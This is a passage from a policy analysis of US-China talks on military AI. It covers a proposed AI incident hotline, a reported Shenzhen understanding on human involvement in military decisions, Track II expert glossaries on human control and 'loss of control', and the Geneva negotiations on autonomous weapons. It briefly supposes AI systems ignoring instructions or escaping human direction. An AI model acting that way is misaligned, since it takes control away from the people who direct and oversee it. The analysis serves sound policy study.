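Lonergan, a political scientist, published her analysis in the defence journal War on the Rocks on 6 November, between the Washington and Shenzhen meetings. She classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they have no means of enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's work on AI or change the balance of AI power between them.

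This classification changes how to judge them. An arms control agreement fails if one side cheats and the other cannot tell. A hotline forbids nothing, so there is no cheating to detect, and it fails if nobody uses it when it is needed.

Lonergan also explains why the two countries might accept this much and no more. Both expect AI to improve their intelligence, targeting and command, and neither wants to give up those gains, but both also fear what AI might do in a crisis. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Its leaders also worry that AI could threaten Communist Party rule, a concern Washington has no reason to share. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, made a similar point about the limits of cooperation in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi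 summit?* (2026). She said both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but both value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

Suppose an American drone loses contact with its operators near Taiwan, and its software steers it towards a Chinese warship. The ship's captain sees what looks like an attack. If an American officer calls within minutes to say that the drone has malfunctioned, Chinese commanders have a reason to wait. They can also check whether other American forces are moving, so they don't have to rely on the caller's word alone. Neither side has to reveal how its software works. The American and Soviet navies, though still enemies, accepted rules for their encounters for similar reasons in the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972.

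Such a call works better if the people on each end already know each other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. After the September summit, analysts told reporters that its working groups could keep disputes from escalating (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

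The main objection to a hotline is that a rival can stop answering when a call matters most. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to the American defence secretary. A government could also lie, blaming a deliberate probe on a drone malfunction. AI makes that excuse more believable, since outsiders cannot easily reconstruct why a complex system behaved as it did. After a few doubtful excuses, the other side would be less likely to believe an honest call. Leaders who can point to a hotline may also feel less pressure to accept real limits.

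Bessent and He run the AI talks alongside the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could also interrupt the AI talks. The early evidence is mildly encouraging. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, and Trump and Xi still met three days later.

A channel is worth having despite these objections, because it requires little of either country and might prevent a disaster. But the objections are good reasons not to depend on it, and to settle how it will work before anyone needs it.

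### What an incident channel needs

Nobody has said publicly which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz noted when it was announced. Bessent later spoke of "serious incidents", but that phrase doesn't set a clear threshold. If the threshold is low, officials will spend their time on routine software faults and each side will learn much about the other's weaknesses, but if it is too high, the call may come after commanders have already reacted.

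Translation adds a difficulty because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In its English reports on the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua said Xi called for cooperation on AI's "safety risks" in one version and its "security risks" in another published less than an hour later. The two English terms suggest different kinds of incident. A safety incident might be a model ignoring its instructions, while a security incident might be a criminal gang using a model to attack a power company. An agreement would need to give examples of both kinds in both languages.

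Governments would least like to report the incidents that matter most for nuclear weapons. If AI software in a warning centre falsely reported a missile attack, telling the rival would help explain any sudden alert that its satellites had detected, but it would also reveal that the warning system could be fooled. Moscow kept the false alarm of September 1983 secret for years. A workable rule might therefore require notice only when an error has caused movement that the other side can see, such as bombers taking off.

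Officials would also have to learn of an incident before they could report it. Private companies develop most advanced AI, so a government needs its own way to hear from them quickly. It then needs staff on duty at all hours who can understand a technical message in two languages and reach military commanders. Bessent and He are economic officials who command no forces. According to CBS News, the September summit also produced a decision to speed up work on military crisis communications. The governments have not explained how that work relates to the AI channel, so it is unclear which line an officer would use if a military AI system went wrong.

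The last requirement is a duty to answer. The two governments could agree to acknowledge every message within, say, fifteen minutes, even if only to say that they were looking into it. They could also test the line every week, so that a technical fault would be a less likely explanation for silence. China or the United States might still fail to answer in a crisis, but that would then break a promise.

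### Was there a November session?

Bessent described the next stage in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

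Public reporting up to early December does not show whether the promised November session took place. Officials may have counted their conversations around the Shenzhen summit as that session, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue, or they may have met without announcing it. More is known about the trade talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries' new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that the governments might want to begin with something easy.

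### The Shenzhen formula

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the American television channel CNBC that they had agreed on military AI and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. Reuters quoted three versions of the agreement from the interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
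- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

Beijing's published account contains nothing that matches Bessent's wording. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's risks and keep AI under human control. This was again Xi's own proposal about AI in general. The same report records one joint decision about the relationship, a plan of action for building "strategic stability", so Chinese officials were willing to list some agreements. The White House does not appear to have published Bessent's wording either.

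The presidents may well have agreed in conversation to what Bessent described, and Beijing may have preferred not to publicise it. Or Xi may have repeated the familiar line about human control, and the American side may have understood it as a promise about military operations. Bessent's account is believable because the formula doesn't contradict earlier Chinese statements. But the evidence for an agreement at Shenzhen is a television interview, and another government could not hold China to that as it could to the sentence both governments endorsed at Lima.

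Taken at face value, Bessent's formula goes well beyond Lima because it covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. Its scope depends on which of the three versions the presidents accepted. A rule that people must be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes would cover every target that software chose, while a rule limited to "major" actions could leave out most of those targets.

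"Major" might refer to the number of weapons, the expected deaths or the political consequences, and these measures can conflict. A single drone shooting down a Chinese patrol aircraft would be a small operation, but it could start a war. American and Chinese forces are more likely to meet in small encounters like this than in a planned offensive. The governments may have wanted an exception for small actions because warships carry guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles when the crew has no time to react. An exception for missile defence would be narrower and easier to define than one for everything short of a "major" action.

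The word "involved" is as loose as "involvement" in the Western nuclear pledge, and might cover even a general who only receives a report after each strike. The third version has a further problem, because "launched" applies the rule only to the start of an operation. If a commander approved a ten-day campaign against an enemy's air defences, and software then selected and attacked a thousand targets without further approval, the campaign would comply because a human was involved when it began. If the rule applied to each decision to attack, the commander would need staff to examine a hundred targets a day.

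Bessent's first version also assumes, oddly, that AI "makes" the decisions in which humans should be involved. This wording may leave out decision support altogether, because a system that only recommends a strike does not make the decision. Experts from the two countries have tried to write more precise limits in unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University.

Even a precise rule would bind only the American and Chinese militaries. Trump and Xi also met President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, and the three announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). But Bessent presented the formula on military AI as an understanding between Trump and Xi alone.

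### No global rules, and a meeting in Miami

Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported that on the day of the Shenzhen meeting Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, warning that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to remain under human control. Trump's position is compatible with Bessent's formula because a rule about who must approve a military operation does not restrict what American companies can build. Bessent told CNBC that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Trump's position would be harder to maintain if the two governments tried to verify the rule. Inspectors would need to know something about military software and perhaps about the commercial models inside it, and an administration opposed to international AI rules would probably resist that.

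Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Reuters named two matters left for that meeting: cuts to tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each country, and the future of a tariff truce that runs until 10 January 2027. It did not list AI.

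## Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts

By April 2024, seven months before the Lima summit, a group of American and Chinese experts had agreed that people must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The group was part of a Track II dialogue, which is a set of unofficial talks between experts from rival states, often held with their governments' knowledge. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run the dialogue since October 2019.

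### Who takes part and how it works

Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, said the idea for the dialogue came out of a Tsinghua conference in July 2019. She was speaking in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue on the American side, said both countries were investing in military AI with little trust between them and hardly any contact on the subject. The founders believed that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between two superpowers and then reached other countries, and they hoped norms on AI could spread the same way. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, both private funders, have paid for the meetings.

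No participant represents a government, but some have been close to one. Colin Kahl, who has led the American team, was the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists two retired senior colonels on the Chinese team, along with a few "important team members who prefer not to be identified". *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026 and that CISS does research for China's foreign ministry.

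The teams published nothing for the first few years so that participants could speak privately. Before the early rounds each side wrote memos, and Meserole thinks the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. An American planner who believes the Chinese don't understand these failures will expect them to field unsafe weapons quickly, and may cut corners to keep up. The planner has less reason to do so once Chinese experts have shown in writing that they understand the dangers.

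Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, another American research institute, introduced scenarios and later war games. A typical scenario involved an accident with an AI-enabled weapon that could have belonged to either country. Schneider wondered whether the group was ready to discuss nuclear use, and found that it was. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to keep an accident during a conventional war from escalating. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios, and their different choices showed what each feared most.

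### Two glossaries instead of one

The experts found early on that they were using the same words to mean different things. In September 2023 they still planned to publish a joint glossary, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). The Chinese had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and 25 terms were on both lists. Xiao said they were encouraged that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of work.

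By early 2024 the teams had stopped looking for shared definitions and were comparing their own. That August each side published a glossary, Brookings (2024) for the Americans and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) for the Chinese. In March 2025 each side added nine terms about risk, chosen from 20 they had discussed in Munich (Tsinghua CISS, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*, 2025). The Americans added one more term in January 2026, apparently "loss of control", which the Chinese had defined a few weeks earlier (Tsinghua CISS, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, 2025).

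| Term | American experts' definition | Chinese experts' definition |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Operators decide consciously, know enough to ensure that the attack is lawful, and have proper training and a tested weapon | A person confirms at critical points, such as verifying the target and just before the strike |
| Autonomous weapon | Can select and attack targets without further human action, even if an operator is able to override it | "Unacceptable" if lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human prediction; otherwise "acceptable" if it stays under human control |
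| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee the system | The system does not follow the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

The American definition of meaningful human control is mainly about what the operator knows, while the Chinese one is about when a person must act. Suppose a commander with a well-trained crew sends ten thoroughly tested drones to destroy radars in an area she knows has no civilians. Her single informed decision could count as meaningful human control over all ten attacks under the American definition. The Chinese definition would require a person to confirm each target before the strike, so every drone would need a radio link that the enemy could jam.

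The Chinese definition is easier to meet than the American one when the person approving a strike knows little about it. Jeong and Yeo, in *Preventing Blind Trust*, mention reports that Israeli operators spent as little as 20 seconds checking each target proposed by Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza. Such a check could count as confirmation under the Chinese definition, but an operator could hardly learn enough in 20 seconds to satisfy the American one.

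A treaty drafter would have to decide whether people must approve each target or only the mission, what they must know when they approve it, and what a weapon should do if it loses contact. Requiring an informed decision on every target would combine the two definitions, but it would rule out weapons that both militaries may want. Neither government has to accept its experts' wording. The Chinese experts note that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term. The American experts took their definition from a 2015 think-tank paper, while the Pentagon's directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

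The Chinese glossary also has a broader entry for "controllability", which it treats as another name for human control. Under this entry, people must be able to supervise a system and suspend or stop it, but they don't have to confirm each strike. Xi's repeated line about keeping AI under human control is closer to this entry, so adding or leaving out the word "meaningful" could change what China had promised. The entries on meaningful human control deal with weapons, so a nuclear agreement would still need its own wording for warning systems and software that advises a president.

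The definitions of autonomous weapons differ even more. A drone that chose its own targets but had an off switch would be autonomous under the American definition but would fall outside the "unacceptable" class described in a Chinese government paper. If each country applied its own experts' definition, a ban on "autonomous weapons" would cover many systems for the United States and almost none for China.

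The definition of "loss of control" matters for the AI incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026. If a patrol drone followed the wrong ship but its operators could recall it at any time, this would count as loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the drone was not doing what they intended. It would not count under the American definition, because they could still direct the drone. One government might therefore report a fault that the other considered too minor to mention.

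Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Chinese entry, suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to judge a state's control over armed groups or individuals. A state has "effective control" over an act if it ordered that act, and "overall control" over a group if it helps plan the group's operations as well as funding, training or equipping it. If a cyber-defence program launched a counterattack that nobody ordered, its government would not have had effective control of the counterattack, but it may have had overall control of the program, because it deployed the software and planned its missions. That government would probably prefer the effective-control test and the victim the overall-control test, but Li does not choose between them.

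The American and Chinese experts' separate definitions give negotiators a list of points to settle. A joint definition of human control loose enough for both teams to sign in 2024 would probably have hidden their disagreement about when a person must approve a strike. Jeong and Yeo regret that the two sides have not agreed on a single glossary. They also write, incorrectly, that the American experts left out meaningful human control.

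### Ranking the dangers

Negotiators also have to decide which uses of AI to discuss first. Melanie Sisson, a Brookings researcher in the dialogue, proposes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that the two governments begin by agreeing on a method for ranking these uses. She divides the causes of an AI-driven military crisis into technical failures and government decisions. The failures include errors that engineers can identify, errors they cannot, and signals distorted by nature, as when sunlight caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983.

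She offers three methods. Governments could multiply the probability of each kind of crisis by its seriousness, count the scenarios in which each type of system could cause one, or start with the systems closest to deployment. She admits that nobody has an accepted way to estimate the probabilities, that some scenarios are unforeseeable, and that forecasts of deployment need constant updating.

The agenda could change depending on whether risks are ranked by seriousness alone or by closeness to deployment. A machine that launched nuclear weapons by itself would rank first by seriousness but low by closeness to deployment, since no government is known to be planning one. Software that interprets satellite images would move up in the second ranking because militaries already use it. The Lima sentence covers autonomous nuclear launch but not this software.

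Even the seriousness of a risk is hard to define. The American glossary sets the threshold for a "catastrophic" risk at permanent harm to a fifth of a nation's people, or the immediate loss of half its infrastructure or livable environment. It cites a book about Pentagon planning in the 1960s for these figures. A fifth of Americans is nearly 70 million people, so the destruction of New York City alone would not qualify.

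Sun Chenghao, a CISS researcher who replied to Sisson, agrees that the probabilities cannot be calculated and considers closeness to deployment the most practical test. Sun would deal with the nearest dangers first but keep watching the others, because immature technologies can suddenly come into use. In another reply, Xiao welcomes the ranking as a technical subject that the two countries could discuss despite their mistrust. None of the three ranks any actual systems.

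Sun and Xiao also use "red lines" differently in their replies. Sun means military uses of AI that states should rule out, while Xiao means sensitive areas where the two countries cannot cooperate. An official who proposed "talks on red lines" could therefore be inviting the other side either to negotiate a ban or to list the subjects it refused to discuss.

Kahl's reply includes measures that governments could adopt without a ranking. In one, the United States and China would pledge that a person must authorise any use of weapons when their forces meet in peacetime, for example when a fighter intercepts a patrol aircraft. This would cover small encounters, which might not count as "major military actions", the phrase in Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit. In another, the two countries would promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

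### The September 2026 proposals

Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai returned to nuclear command in *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), giving an American and a Chinese view of acceptable uses. Brookings published it about two weeks before Xi's state visit to Washington. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes what each proposed.

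Sisson proposes that only people have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines against AI acting on its own, either to decide on nuclear use or to attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks, a shared definition of meaningful human control, and a military hotline for AI incidents.

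The experts worry that cyber operations could escalate faster than people can follow. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone had worked out what happened. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

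These rules would make an accidental attack less likely, but they would still allow a person to order AI to break into a nuclear command network. Kahl's pledge would forbid that too. A government that found an intruder in its missile-warning system would still be alarmed if it learned that a general had approved the intrusion. The narrower rules may be easier to accept, because a military would not have to give up any operation its commanders wanted. But they apply only to starting an attack. A person could release a program into an ordinary military network, and it could later spread into nuclear systems without breaking the rules, because the two overlap.

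Verification would be difficult. The victim of a cyberattack might find the malicious code but not the order to use it. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist on the Chinese team, said at the 2025 Brookings event that talks about responsible behaviour in cyberspace had led countries to accuse each other of breaking norms, because it was so hard to check who had kept them.

In the 2026 CISS report, Sun calls a ban on all AI in nuclear command unrealistic, although it would avoid the need for some of these distinctions. Sun wants both sides to consider the possible benefits of AI, and proposes breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios down into steps and looking for acceptable red lines among them.

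Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, raises a practical objection to Jiang's hotline. The Reuters report quotes her as saying that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the CISS report, suggests a narrower channel that might partly avoid this delay. Officials would report when an AI-related anomaly occurred, what it affected, whether someone might have faked it and what they were doing to contain it, but they would not discuss blame. Chinese leaders could approve this format in advance, so duty officers could reply without waiting for a political decision.

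### Talks between China and Europe

CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates conflicts, held four similar dialogues with European experts in 2024 and 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists technology companies and international organisations among the participants. The group gave decision-support systems more attention than they receive in the Lima sentence. In one scenario, such a system misidentified a civilian ship, and the countries involved had no standard way to contact each other about the mistake.

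The participants recommended slowing down AI-assisted decisions at critical stages to give people time to judge them. They also wanted to build confidence gradually, starting with technical problems such as bias and unreliable systems. Their published summary contains no agreed definitions or red lines, so it is less useful to a treaty drafter than the American and Chinese glossaries. The summary also proposes inviting defence and foreign-policy officials to observe future rounds, to bring the discussions closer to policy.

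### Did the experts influence their governments?

The best evidence is the wording of the Lima sentence. The experts' April 2024 understanding concerned the "final decision to use nuclear weapons", and the presidents affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". American policy at the time covered every action critical to informing and executing such a decision, so the Lima sentence is closer to the experts' version than to American policy. Kahl said in January 2025 that the presidents had "endorsed this principle".

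But the governments could have agreed on the same sentence without the experts' help, because it was the part of American policy that required the least of China. The Pentagon had already published its nuclear pledge in 2022, when Kahl was its head of policy, so the idea may have passed from the American government to the experts. Qi writes that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example. No published draft or official's account traces the Lima wording to the dialogue. The experts may have helped in a smaller way, by showing American officials that well-connected Chinese specialists could accept such a sentence.

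The evidence from 2026 is weaker. The governments announced an AI incident channel about two weeks after Jiang proposed a hotline, but the two countries already had a military crisis line, and the idea was not new. The details they have published about the channel do not include the experts' more specific limits on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. When Reuters reported on the proposals in mid-September, neither government had publicly endorsed them.

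### What unofficial experts cannot say

At the 2025 Brookings event, an audience member asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI differed. Schneider replied that no one in the dialogue could "speak directly for either side's military", and added that the United States had published policies on military AI while the group was still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. The experts also cannot disclose how real systems work. Retired officers may know how commanders used to make decisions, but not what software command centres use today.

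Xiao replies that scholars should prepare the ground while governments are not ready to talk. Because scholars lack official authority, they can also discuss an accidental nuclear war without either country appearing to make an offer or a threat. According to aisafetychina, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, such experts' views are not official but still help shape the domestic debate.

This is a good argument for the talks as preparation, but the experts' statements are still not evidence of what either military does. An American negotiator who mistook the Chinese glossary for Chinese policy might assume that a person confirms every strike, which the People's Liberation Army has not promised. The glossary is more useful as a source of questions that only Chinese officials could answer, such as whether a weapon may attack after an enemy has jammed its radio link. Inviting officials to observe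 the talks, as the China-Europe group suggests, would bring those questions to them sooner, but the experts might then speak less freely.

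## Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva

The American and Chinese experts disagreed over whether a person must approve each target or only the mission. Diplomats in Geneva have argued over similar questions since 2013, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) put autonomous weapons on their agenda. In September 2026 they agreed on a definition of these weapons and a set of rules for using them. Two months later they failed to agree to negotiate a treaty based on those rules.

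### How the Convention works

Governments adopted the Convention in 1980. Its separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each binds only the countries that accept it. The Convention has 128 parties, but only 111 had accepted the laser protocol by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based largely on conference documents. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the laser protocol because governments agreed to it in 1995, before armies had used such lasers in war.

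The parties decide by consensus, so a government with mild doubts can let a proposal pass by staying silent, but any single party can block it. A party can also object to the agenda or the rules of procedure without arguing about weapons. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules unless the meeting restricted observers, so the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The next annual meeting skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

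In return for this veto, the Convention has members that many humanitarian treaties lack, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

### From expert meetings to a draft

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Any party can take part in the group, and most of its members are diplomats, lawyers and military officers.

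In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, which the parties endorsed that November. Under them, international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons. People remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles neither define an autonomous weapon nor ban one, so governments with opposite aims could accept them. Russia and India still cite them as proof that the Convention works.

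The group then stalled. Its July 2022 report contained no prohibitions or regulations, although every proposal except Russia's had included both, according to *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty. In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

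That formula allowed supporters and opponents of a treaty to work on the same text. The group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined their proposals into a "rolling text" in 2024, and delegates revised it during formal sessions and informal consultations. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to use it as the basis for negotiations. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 parties to the Convention.

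The chair's final task was to get everyone else to agree. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had thought the group might fail because governments still disagreed about how to define these weapons and about human control. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after delegates removed some of the strongest provisions.

### What the draft would ban

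The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) shows what delegates had provisionally accepted before the final cuts. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons joined with technology that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets. For example, a drone sent to destroy any tank it finds in a valley before noon would count, even though an officer chose the valley, the time limit and the type of target.

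The definition does not cover software that only recommends targets to an officer. Rules based on it would therefore not apply to most of the AI that armies now use in targeting, including systems whose operators approve strikes after a few seconds' thought.

Countries argued at length over the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among those that wanted to keep it, because it was in the group's mandate. Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and others thought it unnecessary, since humanitarian law does not distinguish between weapons by whether they kill. The December draft kept the word but stated that a system was not excluded from the definition merely because someone could use it without killing.

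Under the draft, nobody could use an autonomous weapon that:

- was bound to cause unnecessary suffering, was inherently indiscriminate, or could not comply with humanitarian law for any other reason
- had effects that its users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires in the circumstances
- they were directing against civilians or civilian objects

States would also refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures.

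Most of this restates existing law. Attacking civilians is illegal whether the attacker uses a rifle or a drone. The second prohibition would have the most practical effect. Suppose a commander wanted to send a drone into a crowded town, but engineers had tested its software only in open desert. The drone might work, but the prohibition would rule out the attack because the commander could not know what the drone would do there.

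### What it would only regulate

The draft would permit all other autonomous weapons under conditions, mainly that people exercise "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the weapon's use and effects comply with the law. "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary, so a ship's gun defending against missiles on the open sea might need less supervision than a drone over a city.

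The draft also says that states should limit the types of target a system can attack, where and for how long it can operate, and how many attacks it can make by itself. They should ensure that it cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and that people can switch it off in time or it can disable itself. Before deployment, they should review whether it is legal, test it in realistic conditions and train its operators. They should also reduce automation bias.

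Under these measures, a person does not have to approve each target as long as the people responsible can anticipate and control the results. This is closer to the American experts' definition of meaningful human control than to the Chinese one. The list also uses the word "should," which would leave states considerable freedom even if they later put it into a binding protocol.

In a statement from the final session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch called this structure of prohibitions and regulations a valuable framework. The argument that week was over how much the framework would include.

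### What the final session removed

| Point | Draft of December 2025 | Text adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Includes systems whose operator sets the target parameters | Excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing |
| Unpredictable effects | Use prohibited | No specific prohibition |
| System changing its own mission | Not without human intervention | Left for later discussion |
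| Switching the system off | In a timely manner, or by self-deactivation | Where feasible |
| Targets | Limits on type, and only "military objects" | Appropriate limits on type |
| Attacks on people | No specific prohibition | No specific prohibition |

The new exclusion in the definition seems reasonable. An officer who aims a cruise missile at a particular bridge at a particular time has made the decision to strike it, even though the missile steers itself. A drone that spends six hours looking for any radar would still fall under the definition.

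The other changes weakened the text. At a meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control. Italy's delegate used broad wording, saying people could exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly".

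The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop humanitarian law, had urged governments to keep the ban on unpredictable weapons and add two more limits. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC doubted that such weapons could reliably spare a soldier who was wounded or trying to surrender, and feared that police forces and criminals would eventually acquire them too.

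Its other proposal would allow attacks only on things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The chair's earlier drafts had contained a similar limit. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a drone finds it, whereas a tank is far less likely to have passed into civilian use.

### The conference of November 2026

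The group's report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Review conferences take place roughly every five years and can set the direction of later work.

The United States had submitted a paper on 4 November arguing for a non-binding instrument, which governments could update as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. Seven countries replied on 13 November with a plan for a binding protocol within a year. They were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, and they wanted to settle the remaining disputes while negotiating, without another round of discussion first. A further proposal in the conference papers gave negotiators an extra year. 日本時事新聞 compares these plans with the result:

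| Plan | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven countries | New protocol | Draft for the 2027 annual meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft for the 2028 annual meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted | Instrument with its legal nature left open | Report to the 2028 annual meeting | 10 days a year |

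Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its latest count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news site, describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to negotiating" one, which is a looser test. If all 98 were parties to the Convention, they would make up about three-quarters of its membership, but the campaign's August count included a few countries that were not parties.

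The conference decided by consensus, so the number of governments on each side could not settle the matter. Governments had failed even to adopt the agenda and rules of procedure. Negotiations ran through Friday night, and the conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November.

The final document instructs the expert group to write an instrument by consensus, which goes further than the previous instruction to formulate elements for one. But the mandate does not include the word "negotiate". The group will examine how existing law applies, what would help states to follow it, and whether the law needs further development. It will then recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. That recommendation also needs consensus, so any party that opposes a treaty now can still block one in 2028.

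Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair. For the first time, the group has to produce an instrument, and the United States did not get the non-binding label it wanted, but supporters of a treaty gained no assurance that the work will lead to one.

### Who stopped a stronger mandate?

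Jurist blames major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The Swiss news report that Ziegler quotes names only the United States, "among others". Some other accounts blame Russia alone or add Israel. The conference's final document names no objector.

In a paper of 4 November, the United States opposed binding rules and argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". According to Jurist, Russia also raised procedural objections at the conference. Both governments had stated their opposition publicly, and either could have prevented agreement.

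The evidence against Israel is weaker. On 29 October, Israel, the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea cast the only five votes against a UN General Assembly text that called for negotiations. Israel's vote shows that it opposed the text, but not that it blocked anything in Geneva three weeks later. Belarus also voted no, and nobody seems to blame it for blocking the talks.

India might also have objected if the United States and Russia had given way. In September its ambassador asked for a mandate that left time to "continue deliberations" and warned against stigmatising new technology. If India expected the other two to use their vetoes, it had no need to reveal whether it would use its own.

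### Is existing law enough?

The United States and Russia point out that humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military gain, and to take precautions. Commanders have these duties whatever weapon they choose. If an autonomous drone cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, using it where both are present is already illegal. Both governments also argue that well-designed autonomy could reduce civilian deaths, so a broad ban might keep armies from using a safer weapon.

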